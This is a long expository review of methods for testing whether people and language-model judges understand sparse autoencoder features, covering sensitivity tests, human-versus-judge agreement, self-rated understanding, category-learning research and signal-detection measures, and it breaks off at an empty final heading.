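A description can be right about every example shown and still fail on very similar new text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in an autoencoder with about a million features. For each feature, a language model read 15 activating examples and wrote 10 new texts like them, without using a description. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

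Most features were fairly sensitive. But of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 with a judge, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Sensitivity correlated with the description score at only 0.24.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the new texts were poor imitations by having people compare 102 texts with a feature's examples, without knowing where each text came from. People rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the texts that did activate the feature as indistinguishable.

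These failed texts are the hardest kind of near miss because people can't see what makes them different. Someone who correctly worked out what the examples have in common would still make wrong predictions about these texts, probably with confidence. One likely cause is feature absorption, in which a narrower feature takes over some of a broader feature's cases.

Only 6% of the high-scoring features were inactive on at least half of the new texts, but the problem may be more common. Before testing, the researchers removed 79% of the features, either because they had too few examples or because they often stopped being active when an example was shortened to about 20 tokens. Features that need a longer passage are hard to understand from short excerpts, which may leave out what activates them. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger.

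### Whether a model can stand in for people

Jin and colleagues had three people do the whole task themselves. For each of 30 features, each person read the top examples, wrote a description and predicted whether the feature would be active on 15 new passages. That made 450 predictions per person. On average, 97.3% of a person's predictions matched the judge's. The researchers also scored each feature twice, once from the person's predictions and once from the judge's, and the correlation between these scores averaged only 0.74.

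Both figures can be right because the first compares individual answers and the second compares features. A match rate of 97.3% means that about 12 of the 450 answers differ. If those 12 answers fall on different features, 18 features get identical scores, and the scores for each of the other 12 differ by one answer in 15, or 0.067. That difference is small, but so are the differences between features' scores, because most answers are right and the average score is about 0.92.

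We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose the person's scores and the judge's scores both have a standard deviation of $s$ across the 30 features, and the differing answers raise a score as often as they lower it. The correlation is then:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\frac{12}{30}\left(\frac{1}{15}\right)^2}{2s^2}$$

If $s$ is 0.06, a little less than one answer in 15, the correlation is about 0.75. If the features varied more, with $s$ at 0.15, the same 12 differing answers would give 0.96. The correlation is also unstable between annotators. One annotator matched the judge on 440 answers and another on 439, but their correlations were 0.74 and 0.86.

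Match rates have a different weakness, which is that easy cases inflate them. Two people who each answer "inactive" 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of passages even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the example about round shapes, a third of the passages activate the feature. If that is typical, chance agreement is 56% and a match rate of 97.3% gives a kappa of 0.94. If only 5% of passages activated the feature, the same match rate would give a kappa of 0.72. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether 40 interpretations of features were plausible. They agreed on 92.5% of them, which gave a kappa of 0.83.

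The people and the judge in the study by Jin and colleagues probably agreed far more often than they would by chance. But 14 of the 15 passages in the printed example are clear cases. A person and a judge could disagree on the one near miss every time and still match on 93% of answers. The people also wrote their own descriptions, so the study doesn't show whether they could have used descriptions written by the explainer.

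*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested features without using descriptions. A person or a model saw five short texts, four of which activated a feature about equally strongly, and had to find the fifth, which didn't activate it. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time. Across 56 features of a small language model, people were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the four texts were among those that activated the feature most. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

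These figures show again that a test with only typical cases overstates how well people understand a feature. They also support using models as judges, since the features that people found easy were mostly the ones that Claude Sonnet 3.5 found easy, with a correlation of 0.85. For two people who did a smaller version of the test, the correlation was 0.87. However, the human participants were the researchers, who have much more experience with features than most people. Finding the odd one out may also take only a sense that four texts belong together.

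*RouterInterp* (2026) reports a similar comparison for descriptions of when a language model sends text to each of 25 specialised sub-networks. On 150 texts, two people agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the model judge. The difference was not significant, but the study was small enough that it could have missed a moderate one.

### What else affects the scores

A judge can do well without learning anything from the description if the test items give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such clues in fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions. The software that prepared the tests marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activated the feature and 3.6 in passages that didn't. A simple rule that ignored both the description and the text answered "inactive" whenever a passage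 had the number of marks that the software gave to inactive passages in that test. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 on tests of 500 features, while the language models that had served as judges reached 0.84.

Chen found no sign that the judges were counting marks, and removing the clue didn't change the average score of the one judge tested this way. So the published scores may well be right, but a high score alone is not evidence that the judge used the description. A better check is to give the judge another feature's description. In a simulation test on ordinary text without these clues, the judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations with the right description and 0.01 with the wrong one. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, although a correlation of 0.33 leaves most of the variation in activation unexplained.

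Scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the text, the random sample of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did on all four measures tested. Average scores often stayed about the same while the scores of individual features changed a lot. On three of the measures, the ten highest-scoring features with one random sample of examples overlapped with the ten highest-scoring with another about as much as chance would predict.

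This affects any study that picks features by their scores. In the medical study, the automated scores relied on at most six passages per feature, so some of the 60 best features probably got their high scores partly by luck. If so, they were less exceptional than they appeared, and the experts' success is slightly better evidence about features in general.

Scores can also fail to separate trained models from untrained ones, as Heap and colleagues found with the randomised models described earlier. The gap in scores narrowed as models got larger. A measure of how many different tokens activate a feature was more useful, because features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens only in the trained models.

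### Automated measures for image features

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) built a test for images with difficult cases. The judge, a version of GPT-5.6, saw two photographs that looked similar to the image model but differed sharply in how strongly they activated a feature, and had to choose the one with the higher activation. The researchers tested 1,000 features for each combination of two image models and four photo collections.

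| What the judge had to go on | Birds and cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A written description | 59–63% | 71–74% |
| Top-activating examples | 61–67% | 72–75% |
| Top-activating and low-activation examples | 68–73% | 74–77% |

*Share of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%, from Gu and colleagues. Each range covers both image models and, in the first column, three collections.*

Even a strong model was often wrong when it had only the description, especially for features of birds and cars, which tend to depend on finer details. It did slightly better with the examples themselves, although the same model had written the descriptions from such examples. The descriptions evidently left out some of what the examples showed. Low-activation examples helped more, by 4 to 7 points for birds and cars, as we would expect from experiments on category learning.

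But descriptions can be better than examples. In the medical study, the judge was a much smaller model, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the truth when it used descriptions and 0.31 when it used examples. A weak judge may benefit from having someone else find the pattern, and people might too when the examples are long or technical.

Some measures for image features take less work because they don't use a judge. They calculate, for example, how few features are active at once. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several of these measures with a score based on a language model's predictions, and found that they agreed neither with that score nor with one another. A claim that one set of image features is more interpretable than another may therefore depend on the measure. The score based on predictions is closer to what people do, but the evidence that it matches their results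 comes from the two features described earlier, branches and water.

### What a judge's success shows about people

If a judge predicts a feature correctly from a description, the description contains enough information for that judge, but a person may lack the judge's knowledge and patience. Suppose a feature is active on forty breeds of dog but not on thirty others, and the description lists all seventy. A language model could easily apply the list to thousands of captions. Most people couldn't, because they don't know all the breeds and can't keep so many in mind. The description would get a near-perfect score for a category far more complex than any in Feldman's experiments.

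The existing comparisons don't show models succeeding where people fail. Paulo and Belrose found that people scored higher than Claude Sonnet 3.5 on most features, and took this as a sign that the model wasn't using complicated patterns people can't see. In their study, more capable models' results also tended to correlate more strongly with people's (0.64 for the smallest model and 0.84 for Claude).

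This trend may not continue. A model that is worse than people at a task usually becomes more like them as it improves, but a model that is already better than people can keep improving on features that people find impossible. Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger. Agreement between people and an older judge is therefore weak evidence that a newer judge would agree with them, and researchers who change judges would need to repeat the comparison.

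Such a comparison should give people and the judge the same descriptions and passages, and report results for typical cases, peripheral cases and near misses separately. If the judge were much more accurate than people on near misses, its scores would overstate how well people understand the features, even if the two agreed on nearly every other passage. Explainers could also write for human readers, with limits on length and specialist terms, so that a high score would at least come from a description a person could read and remember.

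## What people report about their own understanding

Researchers can ask people how well they understand something instead of testing them. Their answers reflect how well they feel they understand it, which may differ from what they know. Psychologists have studied this difference with everyday objects, and other researchers have measured it with AI systems. Studies of learned features often collect only these self-ratings.

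### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people would say they understand zippers until someone asks them to explain how a zipper works. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they can explain something in more depth than they can.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which people learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at the start.

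The size of the fall depended on the kind of knowledge. It was much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for stories, such as the plots of films. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports no fall for procedures, such as cooking pasta.

Knowing a feature could resemble knowing a fact or knowing how a device works. A name like "golden retrievers" is similar to a fact, because a person either remembers it or doesn't. Knowing which cases the feature covers may be more like knowing how a zipper works, since a person can feel familiar with the feature without ever having thought about wet puppies or yellow Labradors. If so, people should become less sure that they understand a feature after trying to predict a few difficult cases. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate their understanding before and after a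 prediction task.

One explanation for the illusion is that people answer an easier question than the one the researchers meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" The person wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People who rate their understanding of a zipper may likewise be thinking about how to use one.

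Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students, who explained how a zipper and a manual air pump work. Some had first rated their understanding in general, as in the original study, and others had rated how well they understood the physical workings. With the more specific question, ratings fell much less for the zipper and did not fall for the pump. Part of the illusion therefore comes from the vagueness of the general question. "Do you understand this feature?" is just as vague, because understanding a feature could mean seeing a pattern, knowing a name, predicting new cases or knowing what the feature does in the model.

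Trying to explain one thing can also lower people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found this in three experiments with 831 people. For example, people who had tried to explain a zipper reported knowing less about how snow forms. People often give lower ratings the second time they are asked, so two of the experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing. In a study of features, failing to predict one feature might similarly make people less confident about the next one, even if they understand it well.

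### Feeling and performance with AI systems

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire about how predictable a system feels. People rate six statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior", from 1 to 7. In the first of two studies, 200 people saw how an imaginary system sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The study had five versions, which varied the number of examples and how consistent the system was. Differences between the versions accounted for about a quarter of the variance in ratings, so people's sense of predictability did respond to the evidence.

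The second study used a real but very simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. It makes systematic mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good…" as positive. Another 200 people saw 20 examples, half of them wrong, then predicted the program's answers for new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. There were eight groups of 25:

- Six groups saw the standard program. Two of them got no explanations, two got a heatmap that coloured the words by importance, and two got a bar chart of the same numbers. One group in each pair could also type in their own sentences.
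- Two groups saw versions with random noise added to the word scores, and got no explanations.

People found the program more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, but the format had no clear effect on how many predictions they got right. With only 50 people per format, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The result also mainly compares one format with another, so it is weaker evidence on whether a system feels more predictable with an explanation than without one.

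Noise had the opposite pattern. People clearly made fewer correct predictions, as they must when the program's answers are partly random, but they felt the program was just as predictable. They had few chances to notice the randomness, because only two of the example sentences were repeated. Schuff and colleagues also suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive. In the first study, the coloured shapes gave people nothing similar to rely on, which may be why their ratings were more sensitive.

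If this is right, people's confidence may be least reliable for features that look familiar. Someone who knows a lot about dogs may feel able to predict when the golden retriever feature will activate because golden retrievers are easy to recognise, whether or not the feature matches the breed exactly.

Across all 200 people, the correlation between how predictable they found the program and how many correct predictions they made was only 0.05. But when the analysis adjusted for other differences between people, including how much they trusted the program, those who found it more predictable made somewhat more correct predictions, while those who trusted it more made fewer.

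These two relationships can hide each other because trust and felt predictability tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.56. In a simple linear model, the relationship between felt predictability $F$ and correctness $C$ among people with the same level of trust $T$ is:

$$\beta = \frac{r_{FC} - r_{FT}\,r_{TC}}{1 - r_{FT}^2}$$

Each $r$ is a correlation between two of the measures. If trust had a correlation of −0.2 with correctness, for example, the result would be:

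$$\beta = \frac{0.05 + 0.56 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.56^2} \approx 0.24$$

An overall correlation near zero can therefore conceal a modest positive relationship.

This finding is less certain than the effect of noise. When Schuff and colleagues reversed the analysis, correctness did not reliably predict how predictable the program felt. Both analyses adjusted for the same other differences, so an ordinary linear method would have given the same significance level in both directions. The results differ only because the method fits flexible curves. In any case, a researcher who collects only the ratings can't make this correction, and would learn almost nothing about who predicts well.

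Earlier studies that Schuff and colleagues describe also found that people's opinions of an explanation or tool can differ from how well they perform with it. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal reported that people's ratings of explanations did not predict whether they could anticipate a model's answers. The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people can prefer and trust a decision-support tool that leads to worse decisions than an alternative.

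In a 2019 study, students in classes with active exercises learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because they took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. A page with near misses and weakly activating examples also takes more effort to read than a page of top examples. People could make better predictions from the harder page and still rate it lower, so researchers who choose between displays by asking people which they understand better might choose the worse one.

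### When explanations make a system seem more capable

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, checked people's ratings against a known defect instead of a prediction test. They used systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer. They sometimes gave the systems the pictures in greyscale, and kept only cases where this made the answer wrong. The 160 participants saw the pictures in colour and did not know about the change. Half saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the reasons.

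The systems' reasons could have revealed the defect, but the systems often guessed plausible colours. When asked what season a picture showed, one system with no information about colour answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry".

| The system's ability | Answer only | Answer and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
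| Recognising materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

*Average ratings of systems that saw greyscale pictures, on a scale from 1 to 5, calculated from the results in Sieker and colleagues.*

People who saw the reasons gave higher ratings for every ability, including colour recognition, which the systems lacked. The higher ratings for shapes and materials may be partly justified, because the systems could still see those and the reasons sometimes mentioned them. The higher rating for colours is harder to justify. Still, both groups rated colour recognition lower than the other specific abilities, so they had some sense of what was wrong.

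A fluent written description above a page of examples may similarly make a feature seem clearer than it is, even if the description is too broad. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know something because they could easily look it up or ask an AI system. They might likewise mistake having a machine-written description for understanding the feature.

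### Asking whether a feature is interpretable

Interpretability papers often use much simpler ratings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 non-specialist students and the researchers rated pages of images for features and for single neurons, without knowing which were which. Answers of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" counted as 1, 0.5 and 0. Both groups gave the features higher average scores than the neurons in every layer of the model.

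This is good evidence that the features' examples looked more coherent than the neurons', because the raters couldn't favour features on purpose. It doesn't show how often a "Yes" was a mistake. Because people also find reasons for arbitrary groupings, the scores would mean more if the researchers had mixed in some of the shuffled pages described earlier.

The scores also depend on what the raters see. The researchers found that features in early layers seemed meaningless when they looked at whole images, but made sense when they saw the small patches that activated each feature. So a feature that seems uninterpretable may be understandable when displayed differently.

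Scores were lower in the middle layers, where the researchers found features for things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. They could identify these features only with a lot of effort. Someone working through many pages may answer "No" because the pattern takes too long to find or is hard to put into words. The difficulty fits the research on categories, because the space between two objects is neither an object nor a part, and people have no common name for it.

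### Rating tools for browsing features

Researchers who build tools for exploring features usually ask people whether the tools are helpful. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that lets users search for a concept, such as "superhero", and see a map of features with related descriptions. Users can then read examples, type in text to see whether it activates a feature, and change a feature's activation to see how the model's output changes.

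Twelve computer science students, all with experience in language model research, used the tool and rated ten statements about it from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67, with 4.42 for the statement that the tool helps users check whether a feature matches a concept. The students also had to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", but the results don't include how well they did.

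These ratings suggest that people with this background find the tool pleasant and easy to use. They are weak evidence that it helps people understand features, because users may not notice when they have misunderstood one. Participants may also rate a tool more generously when the people who made it are asking.

A demonstration of the same tool is more informative than the ratings. An expert looked at a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics" and noticed that one of the passages that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory. After testing more text, the expert concluded that the feature mainly responds to the word "plant", although it is also associated with vegetation. Someone who had read only the description could have rated the feature as perfectly clear.

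In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), five PhD students used a tool to explore the features of a model that sorts news articles by topic. They liked the tool but had trouble reproducing some features' behaviour with text they typed in. One reason was that the tool showed only a few words around each active token, while the rest of the article could also affect the activation.

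Kerrigan and colleagues concluded that users need better ways to check their understanding. Both tools already show how a feature responds to text that users type in. If the tools prompted users to predict the response first, they would collect prediction data during normal use, and users would find out how often they were wrong.

### Why ratings are still worth collecting

The most obvious advantage of ratings is that they are easy to collect. The 16 students spent about two hours each and needed no special training. For a prediction task, researchers also have to find suitable peripheral cases and near misses for every feature. Researchers with thousands of features to study could use ratings to decide which ones to test first, as long as they also test a random sample of the rest. Otherwise, they would not learn how many features people can predict despite a low rating.

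Ratings can also reveal ambiguity if researchers report how much people agree. Suppose ten people rate two features. All ten answer "Maybe" for one, while five answer "Yes" and five "No" for the other. Both features score 0.5, but nobody is sure about the first pattern, while only some people see or accept the second. Short descriptions would reveal more. If everyone answers "Yes" to the golden retriever feature, but half write "golden retrievers" and half write "dogs", the page doesn't show clearly how general the feature is.

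People act on their confidence whether or not it is justified. The researchers who collected the "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" answers also used features to correct an image classifier that relied on misleading clues. For example, it relied partly on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds, so they turned off a feature they had identified as responding to bird feeders. Someone who does this with a feature they have misunderstood could remove useful information from the model.

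Someone who is unsure about a feature will probably test it before changing the model, but someone who is wrongly confident may not. To find out how often people are wrongly confident, researchers need to ask for confidence in each prediction. One overall rating can be almost the same for features that people understand well and badly, as Colin and colleagues found when they compared six models. Suppose someone is 90% sure of every prediction, and is right about 19 of 20 typical cases but only 4 of 10 near misses. Their confidence is about right for typical cases and far too high for near misses, but their average accuracy of 77% makes them look only slightly overconfident.

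## Whether the studies measure comprehension

Someone who predicts typical cases correctly may understand a feature or may have found one cue that happens to work for those cases. Psychologists met the same problem in studies of category learning, where people who could sort every item correctly sometimes knew little else about the categories.

### What people learn by sorting

Most experiments on category learning use classification, in which people sort items and find out whether they were right. In inference learning, people know the category and have to fill in a missing attribute. For example, a classification learner might have to decide whether a photograph shows a golden retriever or a crow. An inference learner would know that it shows a golden retriever and have to decide whether its hidden ears are floppy or pointed. The classification learner could get every answer right without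 noticing the ears, because fur is enough to tell retrievers from crows.

In *Category Learning by Inference and Classification* (1998), Yamauchi and Markman compared learning by inference, by classification, and by a mixture of both. They concluded that the tasks call for different strategies, and that people form categories to suit the task they learned from. In a 2003 review, Markman and Ross argued more generally that what people know about a category depends on how they have used it.

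*The use of exemplar information in classification-based and inference-based category learning* (1996), an early report of this research, suggests that classification learners rely heavily on the particular items they have seen. Yamauchi and Markman drew each attribute, such as a round head, in either one version or four. The number of classification learners who failed to learn the categories in the time allowed rose from 7 of 24 with one version to 23 of 24 with four. More than 85% of the inference and mixed learners succeeded in both cases. The examples on a feature's page also vary, since different photographs show different heads.

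*Diagnosticity in Category Learning by Classification and Inference* (Chin-Parker and Ross, 2002) looks more closely at what people miss when they learn by sorting. Participants learned about two kinds of invented bug, Deegers and Lokads, which varied in antennae, legs, tail, colouring and eyes. Each attribute had two versions, written here as 1 and 0. The ideal Deeger was 11111 and the ideal Lokad was 00011, so the first three attributes helped to tell them apart and the last two did not. Every bug in the training differed from its category's ideal in one attribute.

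Afterwards, participants saw pairs of Deegers and chose the more typical one. In some pairs, such as 11110 and 01111, both bugs had four of the five usual Deeger attributes, but only the first had all three that separate Deegers from Lokads. Classification learners chose that one 79% of the time. Inference learners chose it 56% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance.

In other pairs, the bug with more of the usual attributes has fewer of the useful ones. For example, 01111 has more of the usual attributes than 11100, but 11100 has all three useful ones. Classification learners preferred 11100 in 65% of their choices and inference learners in 43%. This difference was not quite significant, although the two groups' confidence ratings clearly differed. The researchers replaced eight inference learners but only two classification learners for not learning the categories well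 enough, which may slightly favour inference learning in the comparison.

Half of the participants learned Deegers alongside a different bug, whose ideal was 11000, so the last three attributes were the useful ones for telling the two apart. The same Deeger could therefore seem a better or worse example depending on what people had learned to distinguish it from. The alternatives matter just as much for a feature. For example, fur distinguishes golden retrievers from crows but not from Labradors.

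Psychologists disagree about what inference learners know. Yamauchi and Markman thought that these learners form a prototype of each category. *Comparing methods of category learning* (Morgan and Johansen, 2020) describes how Mark Johansen and John Kruschke instead explained the results with simple rules that link the category's name to each attribute, such as "Deegers have long tails". Such rules give the same answers as a prototype in some cases but not all.

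Morgan and Johansen then tested 120 students on four of the six category types from the 1961 experiments, using drawings of rocket ships. Most students in both groups reported using rules, and the rules largely matched their answers. The researchers concluded that the two tasks don't produce different kinds of knowledge, but that seeing a category's name affects which rules people look for. Their categories had only eight members with three attributes each, which makes rules easy to find. Under either explanation, sorting lets people ignore attributes that don't help them sort.

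Inference learning is better than classification learning only for some purposes. *Cognition of relational discovery* describes an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues on categories defined by relations between attributes. Inference learners did worse than classification learners during training and on test items similar to the training items, but better on items that had the same relations and were otherwise very different. A researcher who used only one of these tests would have reached the wrong conclusion about which group had learned more.

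### What each test of features demands

Studies of features have used several kinds of test, and each allows people to succeed with partial knowledge.

| Task | What a correct answer requires | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two images | A cue that separates strong activation from weak | Ruling out the image that resembles the weak examples |
| Finding the odd one out | A sense that the other examples belong together | Using the way the examples are marked |
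| Rating a description | Seeing that the phrase fits the examples | Accepting a phrase that is too broad |
| Writing a description | Putting a pattern into words | Naming the most obvious subject |
| Pointing | Knowing which part of an image matters | Clicking on the main object |
| Writing new cases | Producing something that activates the feature | Staying close to the examples |

Choosing between two images is the task most similar to classification learning. People see both ends of the activation range and need to find only one difference between them, which may be as general as "animals, not buildings". The task can also be too easy to distinguish good features from very good ones. Klindt and colleagues found that their automated version often gave scores close to the maximum, so they relied on a different measure.

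The odd-one-out test makes elimination harder, but its layout can give the answer away. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version for a model that predicts protein structure. A judge sees five stretches of protein with marks on them and has to find the one that doesn't belong. The four genuine stretches are centred on the point where the feature is most active, so their centres are always marked. When the marks on the fifth stretch were in random positions, a program could pick it out 80% of the time by looking for an unmarked centre, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers avoided this by copying the pattern of marks from a genuine stretch onto the odd one.

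Paulo and Belrose marked random words in the odd text, matching the other texts only in the number of marks. A reader could therefore have found the odd text by looking for marked words that had nothing in common, which takes some sense of a pattern but not much knowledge of the feature.

Descriptions have the opposite weakness to sorting. A person who sees only active examples may learn a lot about what they share but has no reason to notice where the category ends. If a feature responds only to golden retrievers, people might agree on the description "dogs" and rate it highly even though it is too broad.

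Tests that involve writing new cases tend to miss different mistakes from tests that involve judging existing ones. *Semantic Regexes* explains why for automated scores. When a model writes new text from a description, an overly broad description scores badly because much of the text won't activate the feature, but a slightly too narrow one scores well. When a model judges whether existing text fits the description, a narrow description scores badly because it excludes some active cases, but a slightly too broad one scores well. Researchers who use both tests can tell whether a description is too broad or too narrow.

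The same should be true of people if the scoring is strict enough. In the same study, the experts were scored only on whichever of their three phrases activated the feature most strongly, to allow for quirks in how the model splits words into tokens. But someone who thinks that the golden retriever feature means "dogs" could write about a poodle, a pug and a golden retriever, offer a cat as the near miss, and get full marks. Averaging the scores for the three phrases would reveal that the poodle and the pug were mistakes. A cat is also a safe choice of near miss, so it would help if the researchers supplied some harder ones.

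### How the choice of wrong answers changes the score

Suppose a feature is active only on golden retrievers, but a person who has seen a page of examples decides that it means "dog". The person then predicts whether the feature will be active on new photographs. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of active cases for which the person answers "active", here 90%. The false alarm rate, $F$, is the share of inactive cases for which the person answers "active". It is 10% for random photographs, few of which show dogs, and 60% for dogs of other breeds. The rate for other breeds is below 90% because some of them, such as pugs, look so unlike the examples that the person hesitates.

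Psychologists often combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d-prime. It assumes that each photograph gives the person a stronger or weaker impression that it fits, and that the person answers "active" when the impression is strong enough. The impressions from active and inactive cases form two bell curves of equal width. The measure is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

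$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so $z(0.5) = 0$. Similarly, 90% lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so $z(0.9) = 1.28$ and $z(0.1) = -1.28$. For the person in the example:

$$d'_{\text{random}} = 1.28 - (-1.28) = 2.56, \qquad d'_{\text{other dogs}} = 1.28 - 0.25 = 1.03$$

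A value of 0 would mean the person can't tell active cases from inactive ones at all. The person has the same idea of the feature in both calculations but seems to understand it much better when the inactive cases are random photographs.

D-prime separates sensitivity from willingness to answer "active". A more cautious person who answers "active" for only 57% of the golden retrievers and 20% of the other dogs also has a d-prime of about 1. Judged by hits alone, this person would seem to know much less.

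The same model predicts how the person would do when choosing between two images. If $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the expected accuracy is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This gives 97% accuracy when the other image is random and 77% when it is another dog. Someone with the wrong idea of the feature could therefore score almost perfectly in an experiment that uses random alternatives.

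Peripheral cases can lower the score further. Suppose the person answers "active" for only half of the awkward photographs of golden retrievers, such as the wet puppy:

| Active cases | Compared with random photographs | Compared with other dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical golden retrievers | 2.56 | 1.03 |
| Peripheral golden retrievers | 1.28 | −0.25 |

*Sensitivity (d-prime) of the person in the example.*

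The last value is negative because the person is more likely to answer "active" for a poodle than for a wet golden retriever.

Adding a few difficult cases to an easy test barely changes the overall score. If one in twenty of the inactive photographs shows another breed and the rest are random, the false alarm rate rises only from 10% to 12.5%, and d-prime falls from 2.56 to 2.43. Researchers need to include enough near misses to measure performance on them, and to report that score separately.

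The studies also need enough typical cases. With only ten, a person whose true hit rate is 90% will get all ten right about a third of the time, and d-prime has no finite value for a perfect hit rate. Researchers commonly handle this by combining answers from several people or adjusting extreme scores slightly.

### A fuller test

A test of comprehension should include typical cases, peripheral cases and near misses, plus random inactive cases for comparison. Researchers can find the active cases by dividing all the inputs that activate a feature into ten groups, by how strongly they activate it, and sampling from each group. Paulo and Belrose did this and found that odd-one-out accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest group than for the weakest. This method also avoids a problem with the harder image tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, which sampled from the whole collection of photographs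 and may have included some that hardly activated the unit.

Texts that activate a feature strongly can differ in kind as well as degree from those that activate it weakly. In another of Paulo and Belrose's tests, a language model saw five texts that all activated the feature and had to find the one from a different part of its activation range. It found a very weak text among four very strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong text among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. Weak examples alone evidently gave it a poor idea of what the strong ones were like, so a test using only one end of the range would miss part of the feature.

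Near misses are harder to collect. Researchers could use pairs of similar photographs, as Gu and colleagues did, or model-written texts that failed to activate a feature, like those of Tian and colleagues.

Researchers should run every near miss through the model before using it. In the protein study, the stretch meant to be the odd one out activated the feature in 5.8% of trials, mostly for features that are active very often. One feature was active in 22 of its 24 intended odd stretches. In a prediction task, such errors would cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

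Some near misses would be impossible to predict, like the many failed texts in the study by Tian and colleagues that people could not tell from real examples. Studies could address this by having independent raters compare each near miss with the examples, and by reporting results for the indistinguishable ones separately.

The test should also include a control group that sees uninformative examples, as in the experiment by Colin and colleagues that showed people were answering by elimination. People in this group might still do better than chance, for example by assuming that features respond to the main object. The difference in d-prime between the groups would measure how much people learned from the real examples. Borowski and colleagues used a simpler control, in which people saw no reference images.

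A study would need more groups of participants to compare descriptions with examples. When Tian and colleagues gave their language model a written description as well as a feature's examples, the new texts it wrote were less likely to activate the feature. They suspected that some descriptions were too general. People who see both might also trust the description over what they see in the examples.

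Asking people to predict how a feature responds to edited inputs would show which attributes they think matter. In ordinary photographs, golden coats, floppy ears and lawns may often appear together, so a person can predict well without knowing which of them activates the feature. Researchers could take a photograph that activates it, make the coat black or replace the lawn with sand, and ask people whether the feature will still be active. For the language feature that responds to "expected to", they could change the phrase to "likely to", which keeps most of the meaning.

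Zimmermann's 2021 experiment, in which people predicted the effect of covering part of an image, comes closest to this among the studies of visual features. Covering the dog's head shows whether that area matters, but not whether the ears matter because of their shape or their colour. An edited photograph may also be unlike the images the model was trained on, and adding even an ordinary adjective can turn off features that respond to a noun. Researchers therefore have to find the correct answer by running the model on the edited input, not by relying on what they think the feature means.

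Another kind of question, based on inference learning, could be useful. People would see a photograph with one part hidden, learn that the feature is active on the full version, and choose which of two patches belongs there. Someone who had noticed only that the examples show dogs could not choose between a golden coat and a black one. Researchers would first have to run both versions through the model to check that only one activates the feature.

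Finally, the participants should differ in what they know about the subject. Borowski and colleagues compared people with different knowledge of neural networks. Bouchacourt and Brison recruited medical experts but did not compare them with non-experts. Comparing dog experts with birdwatchers, as suggested earlier, could show whether errors come from the feature, the display or a lack of relevant knowledge.

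Most of these elements appear in published studies, but none of the studies described so far combines them all. In particular, no study has measured people's accuracy on near misses for a large random sample of features. The studies with the most participants mainly tested strongly activating cases, and the study in which people wrote their own near misses had 12 features, all chosen because they had accurate descriptions.

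### The case for simpler tests

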